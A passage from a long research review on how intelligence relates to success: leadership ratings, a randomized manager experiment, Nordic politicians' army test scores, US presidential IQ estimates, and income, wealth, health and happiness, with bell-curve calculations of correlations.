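For eight of ten styles of effective leadership, such as inspiring people and setting a strategy, the coefficient was negative and at least weakly significant. Ratings were highest at an IQ of about 120. The theory had predicted 124, assuming that subordinates had an average IQ of 106, and the difference is within the margin of error. Ratings of overall effectiveness and of satisfaction with the leader peaked at almost the same IQ. The theory also predicted that managers far from the best IQ would receive higher ratings for bad leadership styles, such as avoiding decisions, but they did not.

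The evidence that ratings fall at high intelligence is thin. The study included 379 managers, but only 171 of them had test scores. Given the average and spread of those scores, about 38 managers would have been above the peak and about 10 above an IQ of 130. A squared term can also come out negative when the true curve only flattens, because a parabola has to come down again. Antonakis and colleagues checked for outliers, and found that leaving intelligence out made the model's predictions about 11 percent less accurate for managers whose data were not used to fit it. This supports some kind of relationship between intelligence and ratings. The case for diminishing returns is reasonable, but a larger study would be needed to show that ratings fall.

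Raters described how managers behaved and how effective they seemed, so even a real decline in ratings wouldn't mean that very intelligent managers get worse results. Subordinates may dislike a plan they can't understand even when it works. The researchers expect the best level of intelligence to be higher for chief executives, who have less day-to-day contact with staff and do more strategic work. The Swedish pay data show no decline, which fits that expectation. But other people's impressions can matter as much as results for gaining influence.

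### Assigning managers at random

Studies of real managers can't easily separate the manager's effect on results from the team's. The way companies choose managers also distorts the findings. If a company promotes its best salespeople, for example, a manager who had weak sales probably had other strengths that earned the promotion. This can make selling ability look useless or even harmful in the job.

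Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, avoided both problems with an experiment on 555 people at the University of Essex. Teams of one manager and two workers had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems. The manager decided who worked on which type and could change this at any time. A team's score was its score on its worst type of problem, so neglecting any type lowered the team's score. Only the manager could see this score, but the screen didn't show which type had the lowest score, so the manager had to ask the workers.

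Each manager led four randomly chosen teams. The researchers predicted each team's score from its members' individual skill at such problems. They then credited the manager with the average amount by which the four teams beat their predicted scores. A manager one SD better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 SD. Good managers noticed neglected problems sooner, matched people to suitable tasks and kept them motivated.

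In half of the sessions the managers were chosen by lottery, and in the other half the people who wanted the job most got it. The correlations below are between the managers' contributions and their characteristics.

| | Lottery managers (90) | Managers who wanted the job (96) | All (186) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (pattern puzzles) | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Economic decision-making | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
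| Reading emotions from people's eyes | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Extraversion | −0.07 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Self-rated political skill | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Economic decision-making is measured by the score in a resource-allocation game that involves working with numbers and spotting who is relatively best at what. Weidmann and colleagues emphasise this skill, but fluid intelligence was about as good a predictor among the lottery managers and a better one in the whole sample. The abstract of an earlier version, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024), listed both as predictors, while the abstract of the final version, *How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026), lists only decision-making.

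The correlation of 0.22 may considerably understate the effect of intelligence in this experiment. Lasting differences between managers account for only about 5 percent of the variation in team scores, so an average over four teams has a reliability of about 0.2. Correcting for this would raise the correlation to about 0.5, although with 90 managers the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to above 0.9. The correlation could also be too high, because managers solved problems alongside their workers, and adjusting for short tests of individual skill can't remove all of the advantage of being good at puzzles.

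Wanting to be in charge was not a sign of talent. Teams led by people who had asked for the job scored about 0.1 SD lower than teams led by managers chosen by lottery. The difference was at best weakly significant, but it suggests the volunteers were unlikely to have been better. The people who most wanted to manage tended to be extraverted and comfortable with risk, and they were more overconfident about their performance. On LinkedIn, the volunteers listed an average of 4.1 management skills, compared with 2.4 for the lottery managers. If organisations give power to the people who want it most, they may be selecting for traits that have little to do with managing well.

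The experiment used teams of strangers and lasted about two hours, so the researchers also looked for evidence from real careers. They found employment records for 73 of the managers. Managers who scored one SD higher in fluid intelligence had on average 0.13 more promotions a year, and those who performed one SD better as managers in the lab had 0.16 more. Both differences are large compared with the average of 0.25 promotions a year. However, these managers were only about 27 years old, and the researchers also counted a move to a similar job in a richer country as a promotion.

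They also tested store managers at a South American grocery chain and used managers' moves between stores to estimate each one's effect on sales. A manager one SD better than average raised a store's sales by about 25 percent. Among the 94 managers in the skills analysis, those who were one SD better at economic decision-making had effects on sales 0.19 SD higher, but scores on the pattern puzzles made no detectable difference (−0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.18). The chain didn't assign managers at random, and few moved during the study. The company had already selected these people as managers, which would weaken any correlation with intelligence.

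The decision-making game that succeeded in the stores is itself a mental test, so thinking ability may still matter in management. Standard intelligence tests may measure the wrong kind of thinking for running a store, as the largely verbal IQ test did for the two future physicists Terman rejected.

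## Politicians

Economic theory gives a reason to expect unimpressive politicians. Able people can earn more in other jobs, so they give up more by entering politics, and they may prefer to leave governing to others. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this in Sweden, where they could link every candidate in municipal and national elections from 1982 to 2010 to government registers. More than 200,000 people stood for office, and about 50,000 won a seat. For men born from 1951 to 1980, the researchers also had army test scores, most of them from age 18.

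### From the ballot to parliament

Swedish voters choose between party lists, and a party's seats go to the candidates at the top of its list. Voters have been able to mark a preferred candidate since 1998, but this has seldom changed who gets in, so the parties mostly decide which candidates win seats.

Politicians' average cognitive score rises with the level of office they reach. In the elections from 1991 to 2010, losing candidates for municipal councils averaged 0.26 SD above the population mean on the cognitive test, councillors 0.47, mayors 0.68 and members of parliament (MPs) 0.84, or about 104, 107, 110 and 113 on the IQ scale. The army's leadership ratings rise in the same order, though only men with at least a mid-range cognitive score received one. Councillors outscored the local population in 96 percent of municipalities, so a few large cities don't explain the result.

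So politics does select for intelligence, at least in Sweden, but less strongly than these averages suggest, because so few men hold these positions. Only about one man in 17,000 is an MP at any time, and about one in 450 is a councillor. In the bell-curve model, the averages imply a correlation between ability and political success of 0.15 for councillors, 0.17 for mayors and 0.21 for MPs. The same calculation gave 0.27 for the heads of large companies and 0.45 for engineers. The model treats every man as a competitor for the job, although most never think of standing for office. The low figures could therefore mean that parties care little about ability, or that many able men have no interest in politics.

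Swedish mayors score lower on ability than MPs, although Swedes commonly regard the job of mayor as more influential than an ordinary seat in parliament. A mayor runs a municipality's schools, childcare and elderly care. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that ability rises steadily with political power, but in this case it rises with the level of government rather than with influence.

### Politicians and other professions

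Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with other elite groups, using data for 2011. On the army's nine-point scale, the average man scores 5.1 for cognitive ability and 5.3 for leadership.

| | Cognitive mark | Equivalent IQ | Leadership mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 118 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 115 | 5.9 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 113 | 5.8 |
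| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 113 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 113 | 6.8 |
| MPs | 6.4 | 110 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 106 | 5.8 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 106 | 6.1 |
| Losing council candidates | 5.5 | 103 | 5.5 |

The MPs' average here is 6.4, lower than the 6.7 for all elections since 1991. One possible reason is that in 1991 only MPs aged 40 or under had test scores, and people who reach parliament that young may be unusually able. An average of 6.4 would imply a correlation of 0.17 for MPs instead of 0.21.

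Doctors have the highest cognitive scores of any group. Academics come next but have some of the lowest leadership scores, which Dal Bó and colleagues find intuitive because academics don't run organisations, while mayors, MPs and chief executives do. This explanation fits doctors less well, since they match MPs in leadership and score half an SD higher in cognitive ability. Something else, such as an interest in politics or the years that a medical career takes up, must explain why they treat patients instead of governing.

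In the table, mayors had exactly the same scores as the heads of medium-sized companies but earned about a third less. This is also some evidence against the theory that politics attracts people who have no better options.

### Brothers and fathers

Coming from a privileged family does not fully explain why politicians score well, because councillors outscore their own brothers. The gap between councillors and their brothers is 70 percent as large as the gap between councillors and the population. For leadership, it is 78 percent.

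Brothers' test scores usually correlate at a little under 0.5, so the brothers of able people tend to be fairly able too. If parties chose people purely for their own ability, the gap between politicians and their brothers would be only a little more than half of the gap between politicians and the population. The actual gap is larger, so there is no sign that coming from an able family helps once a man's own ability is taken into account.

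On average, the fathers of councillors and mayors earned about as much as other fathers, and the fathers of MPs earned only somewhat more (the 60th percentile). The fathers of doctors and company heads were much more concentrated at the top of the income distribution. Politicians from poor families stand out more from their peers than those from rich families do. Councillors whose fathers were in the bottom quarter for income scored 0.50 SD above other men from such families, while councillors from the top quarter scored 0.39 SD above their peers.

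### Who picks the able candidates

Swedish parties seem to favour abler candidates. Those listed first on a party's list are abler on average than those in any other position, and scores mostly fall from there down the list. The fall is steeper in municipalities where elections are close. Pay also matters, because top politicians are abler where mayors are better paid. But even politicians in parties with almost no chance of a full-time post are considerably cleverer than their neighbours, so many of them presumably enter politics because they care about it.

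Finland gives voters much more say. Parties choose the candidates but usually list them alphabetically, and each voter writes down one candidate's number. In *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (2025), Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues linked the candidates in six municipal elections to their army test scores, and added a smaller sample of just under 1,000 men who stood for parliament. The table shows roughly how many SDs each group's average is above the male population's.

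| | Visuospatial | Verbal | Arithmetic | Wanting to lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Losing candidates for parliament | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| MPs | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Managers | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Engineers with a graduate degree | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.58 |

("Wanting to lead" comes from a questionnaire about taking charge of groups and influencing people.)

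Finnish politicians are above average on the army's general intelligence score, by about as much as Swedish politicians, even though the two countries' electoral systems are very different. Engineers score higher than MPs on all three mental tests, but MPs have a much stronger desire to lead.

Finnish inventors average about 0.84 SD above the mean on the visuospatial test, while councillors average only 0.12. The councillors' advantage is nearly three times as large on the other two tests, so comparing the two groups on the visuospatial test alone would understate how strongly politics selects for intelligence.

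Ability helps both in getting onto the ballot and in winning the election. The average losing candidate for a municipal council scored 0.21 SD higher than the population on the verbal test and 0.16 SD higher in arithmetic. Winners scored a further 0.14 and 0.17 SD higher. In the bell-curve model, each step implies a correlation of about 0.1, and the Swedish figures give much the same result. These correlations are weak, but their effects add up over the several steps of a career.

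Jokela and colleagues also looked at each trait while holding the others constant. About a quarter of the candidates in their data won a seat, and one extra SD of arithmetic ability raised the chance of winning by 4.4 percentage points. Adjusting for education, income and occupation reduced this to 2.5 points, so voters may be responding partly to degrees and jobs, which they can see. Only 1.8 percent of people stood for office, and wanting to lead was the strongest predictor of standing. One extra SD raised the chance by about 0.5 points, compared with about 0.1 for verbal or arithmetic ability. But wanting to lead gave candidates no clear advantage with voters. Similarly, in the Essex management experiment, the people who most wanted to be in charge were no better at the job.

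In a survey about Finland's 2017 local elections, around half of voters said they knew their candidate personally, and the median candidate spent less than €200. Voters in national elections know less about the candidates, but Finnish MPs still outscored losing parliamentary candidates by about a quarter of an SD on the verbal and arithmetic tests.

Finnish voters may even value ability more than the parties do. According to *Right-wing parties take election performance into account when selecting chairman*, a summary from the Finnish economic research institute VATT, the candidates who won the most votes had more education and higher incomes than the people parties chose to chair municipal executives. Those chairs were still more qualified than the average councillor.

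Evidence from other countries is less direct, because researchers there lack test scores. Dahlgaard and Pedersen (2024), in *Inclusive Meritocracy*, examined every Danish candidate from 1990 to 2015 using education and earning power, meaning how much more someone earns than similar people. Candidates were above average on both, and winners were above losers, but the advantage over siblings held up only partly. Thompson and colleagues found the same kind of selection among American candidates for Congress in the mid-20th century, who also came from richer families than average, and Bhusal and colleagues found it among politicians in Nepal. These results are weak evidence about intelligence in particular, because in the Swedish data test scores correlate at only 0.17 with earning power and at 0.51 with years of education.

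A Danish reform in the mid-2000s merged most municipalities and cut the number of council seats nearly in half, but councillors' measured ability didn't change. This is only weak evidence that competition for seats doesn't favour able people. With a correlation of 0.15, such a cut would raise councillors' average IQ by less than half a point under the bell-curve model, which the Danish measures could hardly detect.

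### Performance in office

There is much less evidence on whether clever politicians govern better. Jokela and colleagues scored Finnish municipalities on how many of six financial warning signs, such as a budget deficit or high debt, they avoided. Municipalities whose councillors had higher verbal and arithmetic scores did slightly better. But these may have been better places to begin with, so the researchers also looked at very close races, where luck largely decides whether the more or less able candidate wins. If ability helps, councils where the abler candidates happened to win these races should have healthier finances. The estimates suggested this but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. There was clearer evidence that electing councillors who wanted to lead improved the finances.

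Research on the link between politicians' education and their performance is divided. According to Dahlgaard and Pedersen, Besley and colleagues (2011) found that better-educated leaders performed better, while Carnes and Lupu (2016) found no stable link.

### American presidents

The best-known research on intelligence and success in high office concerns presidents of the United States, and it contains no test scores. Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, estimated the IQs of all 42 presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush by combining three sources:

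- In 1926 the psychologist Catharine Cox had estimated IQs for eight early presidents from what biographies said about their youth. She compared the age at which each boy did something with the age at which children usually do it.
- For 39 presidents, Simonton had a score for "intellectual brilliance". Assistants took descriptions of character from biographies and removed anything that identified the president, and other people then marked which adjectives applied.
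- For 32 presidents, biographers had filled in a questionnaire that measured openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination.

The three measures correlate strongly, so Simonton used the brilliance and openness scores to estimate IQs for the 34 presidents whom Cox had not assessed. The conversion from those scores to IQ therefore depends on the eight presidents Cox did assess, the last of whom, Ulysses Grant, left office in 1877.

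Simonton followed Cox in producing four IQ estimates for each man, covering two periods of youth with and without an upward correction for patchy records. George W. Bush's four estimates are 111, 121, 129 and 139. The average for all 42 presidents is 121 on the lowest set of estimates and 147 on the highest. Reeves (2006), in *Presidential IQ*, noted that newspapers and magazines used the highest set. In that set, Warren Harding, whom historians regularly rank near the bottom, has an IQ of 140. For a position that one person in ten million reaches, an average of 121 would imply a correlation of about 0.25 between intelligence and success, and 147 would imply about 0.55. The estimates are therefore too far apart to show whether intelligence matters more or less for becoming president than for becoming an engineer.

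The IQ estimates may be more reliable for ranking the presidents. Simonton compared them with a measure of "greatness", the average of 12 sets of expert ratings, mostly from surveys of historians and political scientists. Inductivist's blog post *A high IQ for a Prez ain't THAT important* (2009) reports a correlation of 0.31 to 0.35. With so few presidents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.6, even if every IQ estimate were exactly right.

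Intellectual brilliance predicts presidential greatness better than IQ does. Simonton (2018), in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, reports that brilliance correlates with greatness at 0.56 and was the only one of 14 personality dimensions that correlated with it. Brilliance still helped to predict greatness after he controlled for years in office, years of war, assassination, scandals and being a war hero. But brilliance is much broader than intelligence. The adjectives most closely tied to it are "wide interests" and "artistic", and "intelligent" comes fifth. Simonton concludes that intelligence as usually defined is too narrow to be the best predictor of a president's performance.

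Hindsight is a more serious problem than the small number of presidents. Biographers know how a presidency turned out before they describe the president's mind, and any admiration that shaped the description remains after the name is removed. The historians who rate greatness have read the same biographies and may favor bookish presidents. Such effects might be large. In Simonton's earlier study of 342 European monarchs, where the raters knew whom they were judging, intelligence correlated with leadership at 0.67, far above anything found for leaders in studies that used intelligence tests. Range restriction, however, would weaken a true correlation among presidents.

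Other traits may matter more than intelligence. In another study based on ratings, described on History News Network, presidents whom the raters considered bright tended to do better, but assertiveness was the most important predictor of success. Andrew Jackson and Harry Truman both ranked low for intelligence but did well in office.

### Leaders nobody has tested

Almost no world leader has a public intelligence test result. Simonton doubts that any American president has a certified score, and rumours circulate instead. A hoax that spread online in 2001 put George W. Bush's IQ at 91, and during Donald Trump's first term people argued over whether his was 156.

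The Nordic studies show that parties and voters in two stable democracies favour people who are somewhat cleverer than average. No equivalent study has linked test scores to success among autocrats. A dictator may rise through an army, a ruling party or a family, where the people choosing want different things and a rival may end up in prison. Claims that autocrats are brilliant strategists, or mediocre men who were ruthless and lucky, are conjecture.

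## Income, wealth and daily life

Nearly everyone has an education, a job and an income, while few people file a patent, run a large company or win a seat in parliament. Researchers can therefore correlate test scores with success across the whole population, without allowing for how rare a position is. Income is also a crude measure of power, because money buys other people's work and cooperation.

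### Education, occupation and income

The standard estimates come from a meta-analysis that the sociologist Tarmo Strenze published in 2007 and reprinted in a thesis, *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015). It covers 65 samples, mostly American, in which researchers tested people's intelligence at least three years before recording their success. Strenze left out samples limited to college students or to a single employer or occupation, so range restriction is a minor problem, and the corrections are almost entirely for unreliable measurement.

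| Correlation with | Education | Occupational status | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, uncorrected | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Test score, corrected | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Parents' education, occupation and wealth combined, corrected | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| School grades, corrected | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Chance that someone with an IQ of 130 does better than the average person | 91% | 84% | 68% |

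The first two rows use the studies Strenze considers best, which tested people before age 19 and measured their success after 29. Including the weaker studies lowers the corrected figures to 0.43 for occupation and 0.20 for income. The last row applies the bell-curve model to the corrected correlations.

Income comes last partly because many studies measure it too early. The corrected correlation between intelligence and income is 0.01 for people in their early twenties, when many of the most able are still students, and 0.31 for people in their late thirties. It then falls to about 0.24. Stewart-Williams's *Why Two People with the Same IQ Can End Up Living Very Different Lives* describes more recent research that also found general intelligence predicts earnings better as people get older. For one large American survey, Strenze's average over many ages is 0.24, while Macmillan's textbook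 figure *Smart and rich?* gives 0.30 when the participants were in their forties. Income also varies from year to year, and Strenze's correction allows for people misreporting their pay but not for this variation.

Ability also affects income less directly than it affects education. Schools and universities select people with exams that resemble intelligence tests. Employers then pay more to people with more education, but the correlation between education and income is only 0.29. If ability raised income only through education, its correlation with income would be about 0.16 (its correlation with education, 0.56, multiplied by 0.29), which isn't far below the measured figure.

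Much of the rest depends on who people know and what they want. Einiö (2026), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Mixing the Rich and Poor*, studied conscripts who shared dormitories. For men from high-income families, having dormmates whose parents' income was one standard deviation higher raised long-term earnings by 5.7 percent, apparently through contacts in the labour market. Able people also choose some jobs, such as professorships, for reasons other than pay.

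Family background doesn't fully explain these correlations. When Strenze compared test scores with the combined measure of parents' status within the same samples, test scores predicted occupation better in all seven samples where the two differed significantly. They predicted education better in eight of eleven such samples, but income in only two of five. In an earlier meta-analysis, Bowles, Gintis and Osborne estimated the effect of ability on income at 0.15 after controlling for other influences. *More than general intelligence* also cites three within-family studies as evidence that ability itself makes a difference. But parents' status still matters among people with the same score, and it predicts income about as well as ability does.

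In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Herrnstein and Murray argued that intelligence was becoming more important for success in America. Strenze found no consistent trend in its importance in data from 1929 to 2003. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* compares two American cohorts and reports that cognitive ability had similar effects on education and occupation in both.

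### Wealth

Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, used the same American survey to study wealth. The 7,403 participants had taken the armed forces' aptitude test when they were young and reported their finances in 2004. With other factors held constant, each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, but Zagorsky found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. According to Scientific American, people with an IQ of 105 had a higher average net worth than people with an IQ of 110.

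Some people with high IQs also got into financial trouble. *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (Ohio State University, 2007) reports that 7.7 percent of people with an IQ of 75 or below had reached the limit on a credit card, compared with 12.1 percent at an IQ of 90 and 5.4 percent at 115. The share rose again above 115. Among people with an IQ above 125, 11 percent had missed a bill payment.

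Zagorsky's statement to the university that IQ "has really no relationship to your wealth" goes too far, because the estimates hold constant some of the ways ability could make people richer. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that an extra year of schooling added more than $2,200 to net worth and that a divorce reduced it by more than $28,000, so Zagorsky's equations seem to have included both. If able people become richer by staying in school longer, an equation that compares only people with equal schooling will not measure that gain.

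British data show a weak relationship between childhood cognitive ability and adult finances. Gladstone and Barrett (2023) followed 5,858 people born in one week of 1970. Test scores at age 10 correlated at 0.21 with household income at age 46 and at 0.13 with savings.

Some of that difference is statistical. The median participant had saved £6,000, but the mean was about £37,000 and the standard deviation £100,000, so a few large fortunes dominate the correlation. Simpler measures correlated more strongly with childhood ability, at 0.22 for having an investment account and 0.23 for belonging to a pension plan, even though yes-or-no measures usually weaken a correlation. Gladstone and Barrett conclude that ability is related to financial well-being even among people with similar childhoods and similar adult incomes.

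But wealth also depends on things that intelligence tests barely measure, such as inheritance, marriage, house prices and how much of their income people spend. Zagorsky suspected that people with high IQs save less than their incomes would allow, but didn't have the data to show it.

### The best-paid 1 percent

A correlation across the whole population may not hold among the best paid. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared 59,000 Swedish men's scores on army tests of cognitive ability with their average wages over 11 years around the age of 40. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about 1 SD above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The best-paid 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2 percent,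 according to Linköping University (2023).

Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker plateau. Differences in prestige among doctors, lawyers, judges, professors and members of parliament did not follow differences in ability. This fits Dal Bó and colleagues' data, in which Swedish MPs score well below doctors.

Keuschnigg and his colleagues had predicted a plateau because they expected family connections and luck to matter most at the top. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the model by Denrell and Liu behind the expectation about luck. Simulated people with different levels of skill go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. Very skilled people succeed often but are rare. Moderately skilled people are much more common, and those who get lucky early keep winning. If past success raises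 the odds enough, these lucky people fill the very top, and they are less skilled on average than the people just below them.

Even if the plateau is real, extra ability may still raise income. Suppose everyone entered a lottery and one person in a hundred won a huge prize. The richest 1 percent would then be of average ability, even if every IQ point raised ordinary wages. A better test is how income changes with ability. Among Swedish chief executives, pay kept rising with test scores even in the highest group.

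The plateau may not exist outside Sweden either. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with several hundred thousand men in Finland. The Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar below the top tenth of earners, but the Finnish curve gets steeper near the top. Men at the 80th percentile for earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile for ability, men at the 90th were at the 68th, and the best-paid 1 percent were at the 80th. Average earnings also rose with ability across the whole ability range.

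As with the Finnish inventors, the steepening doesn't mean that exceptional ability has a special value, because percentiles are further apart at the extremes. With a correlation of 0.42, the bell-curve model would put the same three groups at the 60th, 65th and 80th percentiles for ability, close to what Terviö found. A steady relationship would therefore produce roughly the Finnish result, but the Swedish plateau needs another explanation.

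The results from the two countries also differ less than the curves suggest. The best-paid 1 percent of Finnish men are on average at the 80th percentile of ability, about 1 SD above the mean, which is almost the same as in Sweden. The results differ on whether the top 1 percent are more able than the people paid just below them.

Terviö couldn't find the reason for the difference, and several candidates don't work:

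- Both studies averaged earnings from age 35 to 45, so a single lucky year isn't the cause.
- The Finnish figures include income from running a business and the Swedish ones only wages, but leaving out business income made little difference in Finland.
- Statistics Finland had replaced the highest wages with a single typical value. This would flatten the Finnish curve, if anything.
- The technical part of the Swedish test puts company heads at a disadvantage to engineers, but this could lower their overall average by only about 0.1 SD. The Finnish curve rises by about 0.4 SD within the top tenth.
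- With 59,000 men, the Swedish top 1 percent contains about 590, so its average has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 SD. The slight dip at the very top could be chance, but the missing rise over the whole top tenth could not.

Owners who take their income as dividends instead of wages would be missing from the top of the wage distribution, and the rules on doing so may differ between the countries. Terviö also suggests that some future top earners in Sweden may not have tried hard on the test, which Swedes took before military service and Finns took after starting it. Neither idea has much evidence. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where some of the Swedish research was done, cautions that the findings may not apply to women or to other countries. Until the difference between the countries is explained, the plateau is a weak basis for general claims about how little intelligence matters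 at the top.

### Can higher ability do harm?

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) looked for a level of ability beyond which more ability makes no difference or makes life worse. They used four representative studies of 48,558 Americans and Britons who had taken ability tests when young, and compared how well straight lines and curves described the relationship between ability and a wide range of outcomes in work, education, health and social life.

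Brown and colleagues found that a straight-line relationship with ability explained between 0.2 and 25.6 percent of the variation, depending on the outcome (correlations of about 0.04 and 0.5). Allowing for a curve explained only another 0.1 percent on average, and most of the larger exceptions did not recur in other cohorts or survey years. They found no threshold above which more ability stopped helping, and no harm from higher ability.

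Representative samples are good for testing the popular idea that IQ stops mattering above 100 or 120, since thousands of the participants scored above 120. They are less informative about extremes, because if scores follow a bell curve, about 1,100 of the participants had an IQ above 130 and only about 65 were above 145. Some outcomes may be exceptions. Gladstone and Barrett found that people with low ability and people with high ability both had less debt than those in between, perhaps because people with low ability can't borrow and people with high ability don't need to.

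### Everyday tasks

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson argued in *Why g Matters* (1997) that daily life is a continuing test of reasoning. Her evidence included an American survey of adult literacy, which set people tasks such as finding the right bus in a timetable or working out the cost of carpeting a room. The hard tasks required people to pick out the relevant information and combine several pieces of it, much as an intelligence test does, but seldom involved difficult words. Only a few percent of adults could reliably do the hardest tasks.

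Gladstone and Barrett point out that someone who doesn't understand compound interest will have trouble seeing why it pays to save early for retirement. But they cite evidence that people with higher ability are more patient, so these people's better finances may not come entirely from better calculations.

A small advantage can add up over many such tasks. If ability correlated at only 0.1 with performance on each task, and the rest were luck that differed from task to task, ability would correlate at 0.58 with average performance over 50 tasks. However, the tasks probably share other influences. If conscientiousness, for example, correlated at 0.3 with each task and was unrelated to ability, ability's correlation with the average would fall to 0.29. Gottfredson's argument therefore makes it plausible that ability matters in daily life, but how much it matters has to be measured.

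Strenze's thesis collects meta-analyses of many everyday outcomes, and the correlations with intelligence are mostly small. They are -0.12 for traffic accidents, 0.10 for popularity in a group, 0.07 for success in negotiations and 0.03 for procrastination. The negotiation figure comes from only five studies with 862 people, so the true correlation could easily be twice as large or close to zero. Popularity and negotiation are more relevant to power than everyday tasks such as reading a bus timetable, but test scores predict both only weakly. Judge and colleagues found that test scores predict leadership somewhat better.

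### Health and length of life

People with higher test scores in childhood tend to live longer. In 1947 Scotland tested nearly all children born in 1936, and in *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, Calvin, Batty and colleagues (2017) followed 65,765 of them to age 79. Each standard deviation higher in test score at age 11 went with a 25 percent lower risk of dying from heart disease, a 24 percent lower risk from stroke and a 28 percent lower risk from respiratory disease. For cancers unrelated to smoking, the difference was very small.

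In 2011, Calvin and other colleagues pooled 16 studies of more than a million people, most of them Swedish conscripts. Each extra standard deviation of intelligence was associated with a 24 percent lower risk of death during follow-up. Death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult age, so this is about the same advantage as being three years younger. The association is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.15, well below the correlations for education and occupation.

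Adjusting for parents' social position hardly changed the link. Adjusting for people's own social position as adults reduced it by about a third, and adjusting for their education reduced it by about half. Ability helps people get education and jobs, so these larger reductions suggest that much of its benefit comes through safer work, higher pay and healthier habits, not that ability is unimportant. An illness in early childhood could also lower both the test score and later health, and adjusting for parents' social position would not remove that effect.

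The advantage also appears in everyday health. The review *Personality and Other Lifelong Influences on Older‐Age Health and Wellbeing* describes a study in which intelligence at age 12 predicted visits to the doctor, sick leave and self-reported health at 52. Gottfredson argues that looking after one's health is another complicated job, which requires understanding instructions and weighing risks. This is plausible for someone managing diabetes, but the effect of intelligence is hard to separate from the effects of money and smoking.

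### Life satisfaction

Intelligence is much less closely related to happiness. Strenze cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies and 2,546 people that found a correlation of 0.05. At that correlation, a person with an IQ of 130 would have a 54 percent chance of being happier than the average person. Some studies of older people find a modest link between ability and well-being, while others find little.

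The correlation is somewhat stronger for satisfaction with particular parts of life. In Gladstone and Barrett's British data, childhood ability correlated at -0.15 with feeling under financial strain at age 46. Household income correlated with financial strain at -0.33, so it seems to matter more than ability does.

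## Why the link differs between kinds of work

About 19 percent of the Finnish inventors studied by Aghion and colleagues were in the top 5 percent for ability, and 17 percent of the heads of large Swedish companies studied by Adams and colleagues were in the top 4 percent. These similar shares don't show that ability is linked equally strongly to success in both kinds of work, because one Finnish man in 74 had a patent and only one Swedish man in 8,600 ran a large company.

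### Allowing for selectivity

The bell-curve model can turn these figures into correlations in four steps:

1. Find how successful a man must be to reach the position. One in 74 means 2.2 SD above average, and one in 8,600 means 3.7.
2. Find the average success, m, of everyone above that line. It is 2.6 SD for inventors and 3.9 for company heads.
3. Multiply m by the correlation r to get the group's average ability. Individuals vary around this average with an SD of about √(1 − r²).
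4. Choose the r that puts the right share of the group above the cutoff for high ability, a, which is 1.64 SD for the top 5 percent and 1.75 for the top 4 percent.

The last step uses the formula

share above the cutoff = 1 − Φ((a − r × m) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. For company heads, an r of 0.21 gives 17 percent, as observed. For inventors, an r of 0.30 gives 18 percent, close to the actual 19. If r were 0.30 for company heads too, about 27 percent of them would be in the top 4 percent for ability, or 40 men instead of the actual 25.

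The same method works for the Swedish professions. The last column uses each group's average score instead of its share of high scorers.

| | How rare | Share in the top band | r from the top band | r from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish physicians | 1 in 135 | 28% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Swedish engineers | 1 in 32 | 19% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Finnish inventors | 1 in 74 | 19% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
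| Heads of large Swedish companies | 1 in 8,600 | 17% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Swedish lawyers | 1 in 205 | 10% | 0.16 | 0.27 |

Ability seems to matter more for inventing than for running a large company, but the gap is only 0.09 by one method and 0.06 by the other, and it depends on just 25 company heads with the top mark. Chance alone could have put their figure of 0.21 anywhere from 0.13 to 0.26.

Comparing Finland with Sweden adds further doubt, because the Finnish scores come from pattern puzzles alone and the Swedish ones from a four-part test. In the model, every man also still counts as a candidate for every position. The gap between Swedish engineers and Swedish company heads is larger, and it is more trustworthy because both groups took the same test.

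The table doesn't divide neatly into technical work and positions of power, though, because physicians are level with engineers. Both professions require a long and demanding education, which selects directly for test scores.

### Selection on several traits

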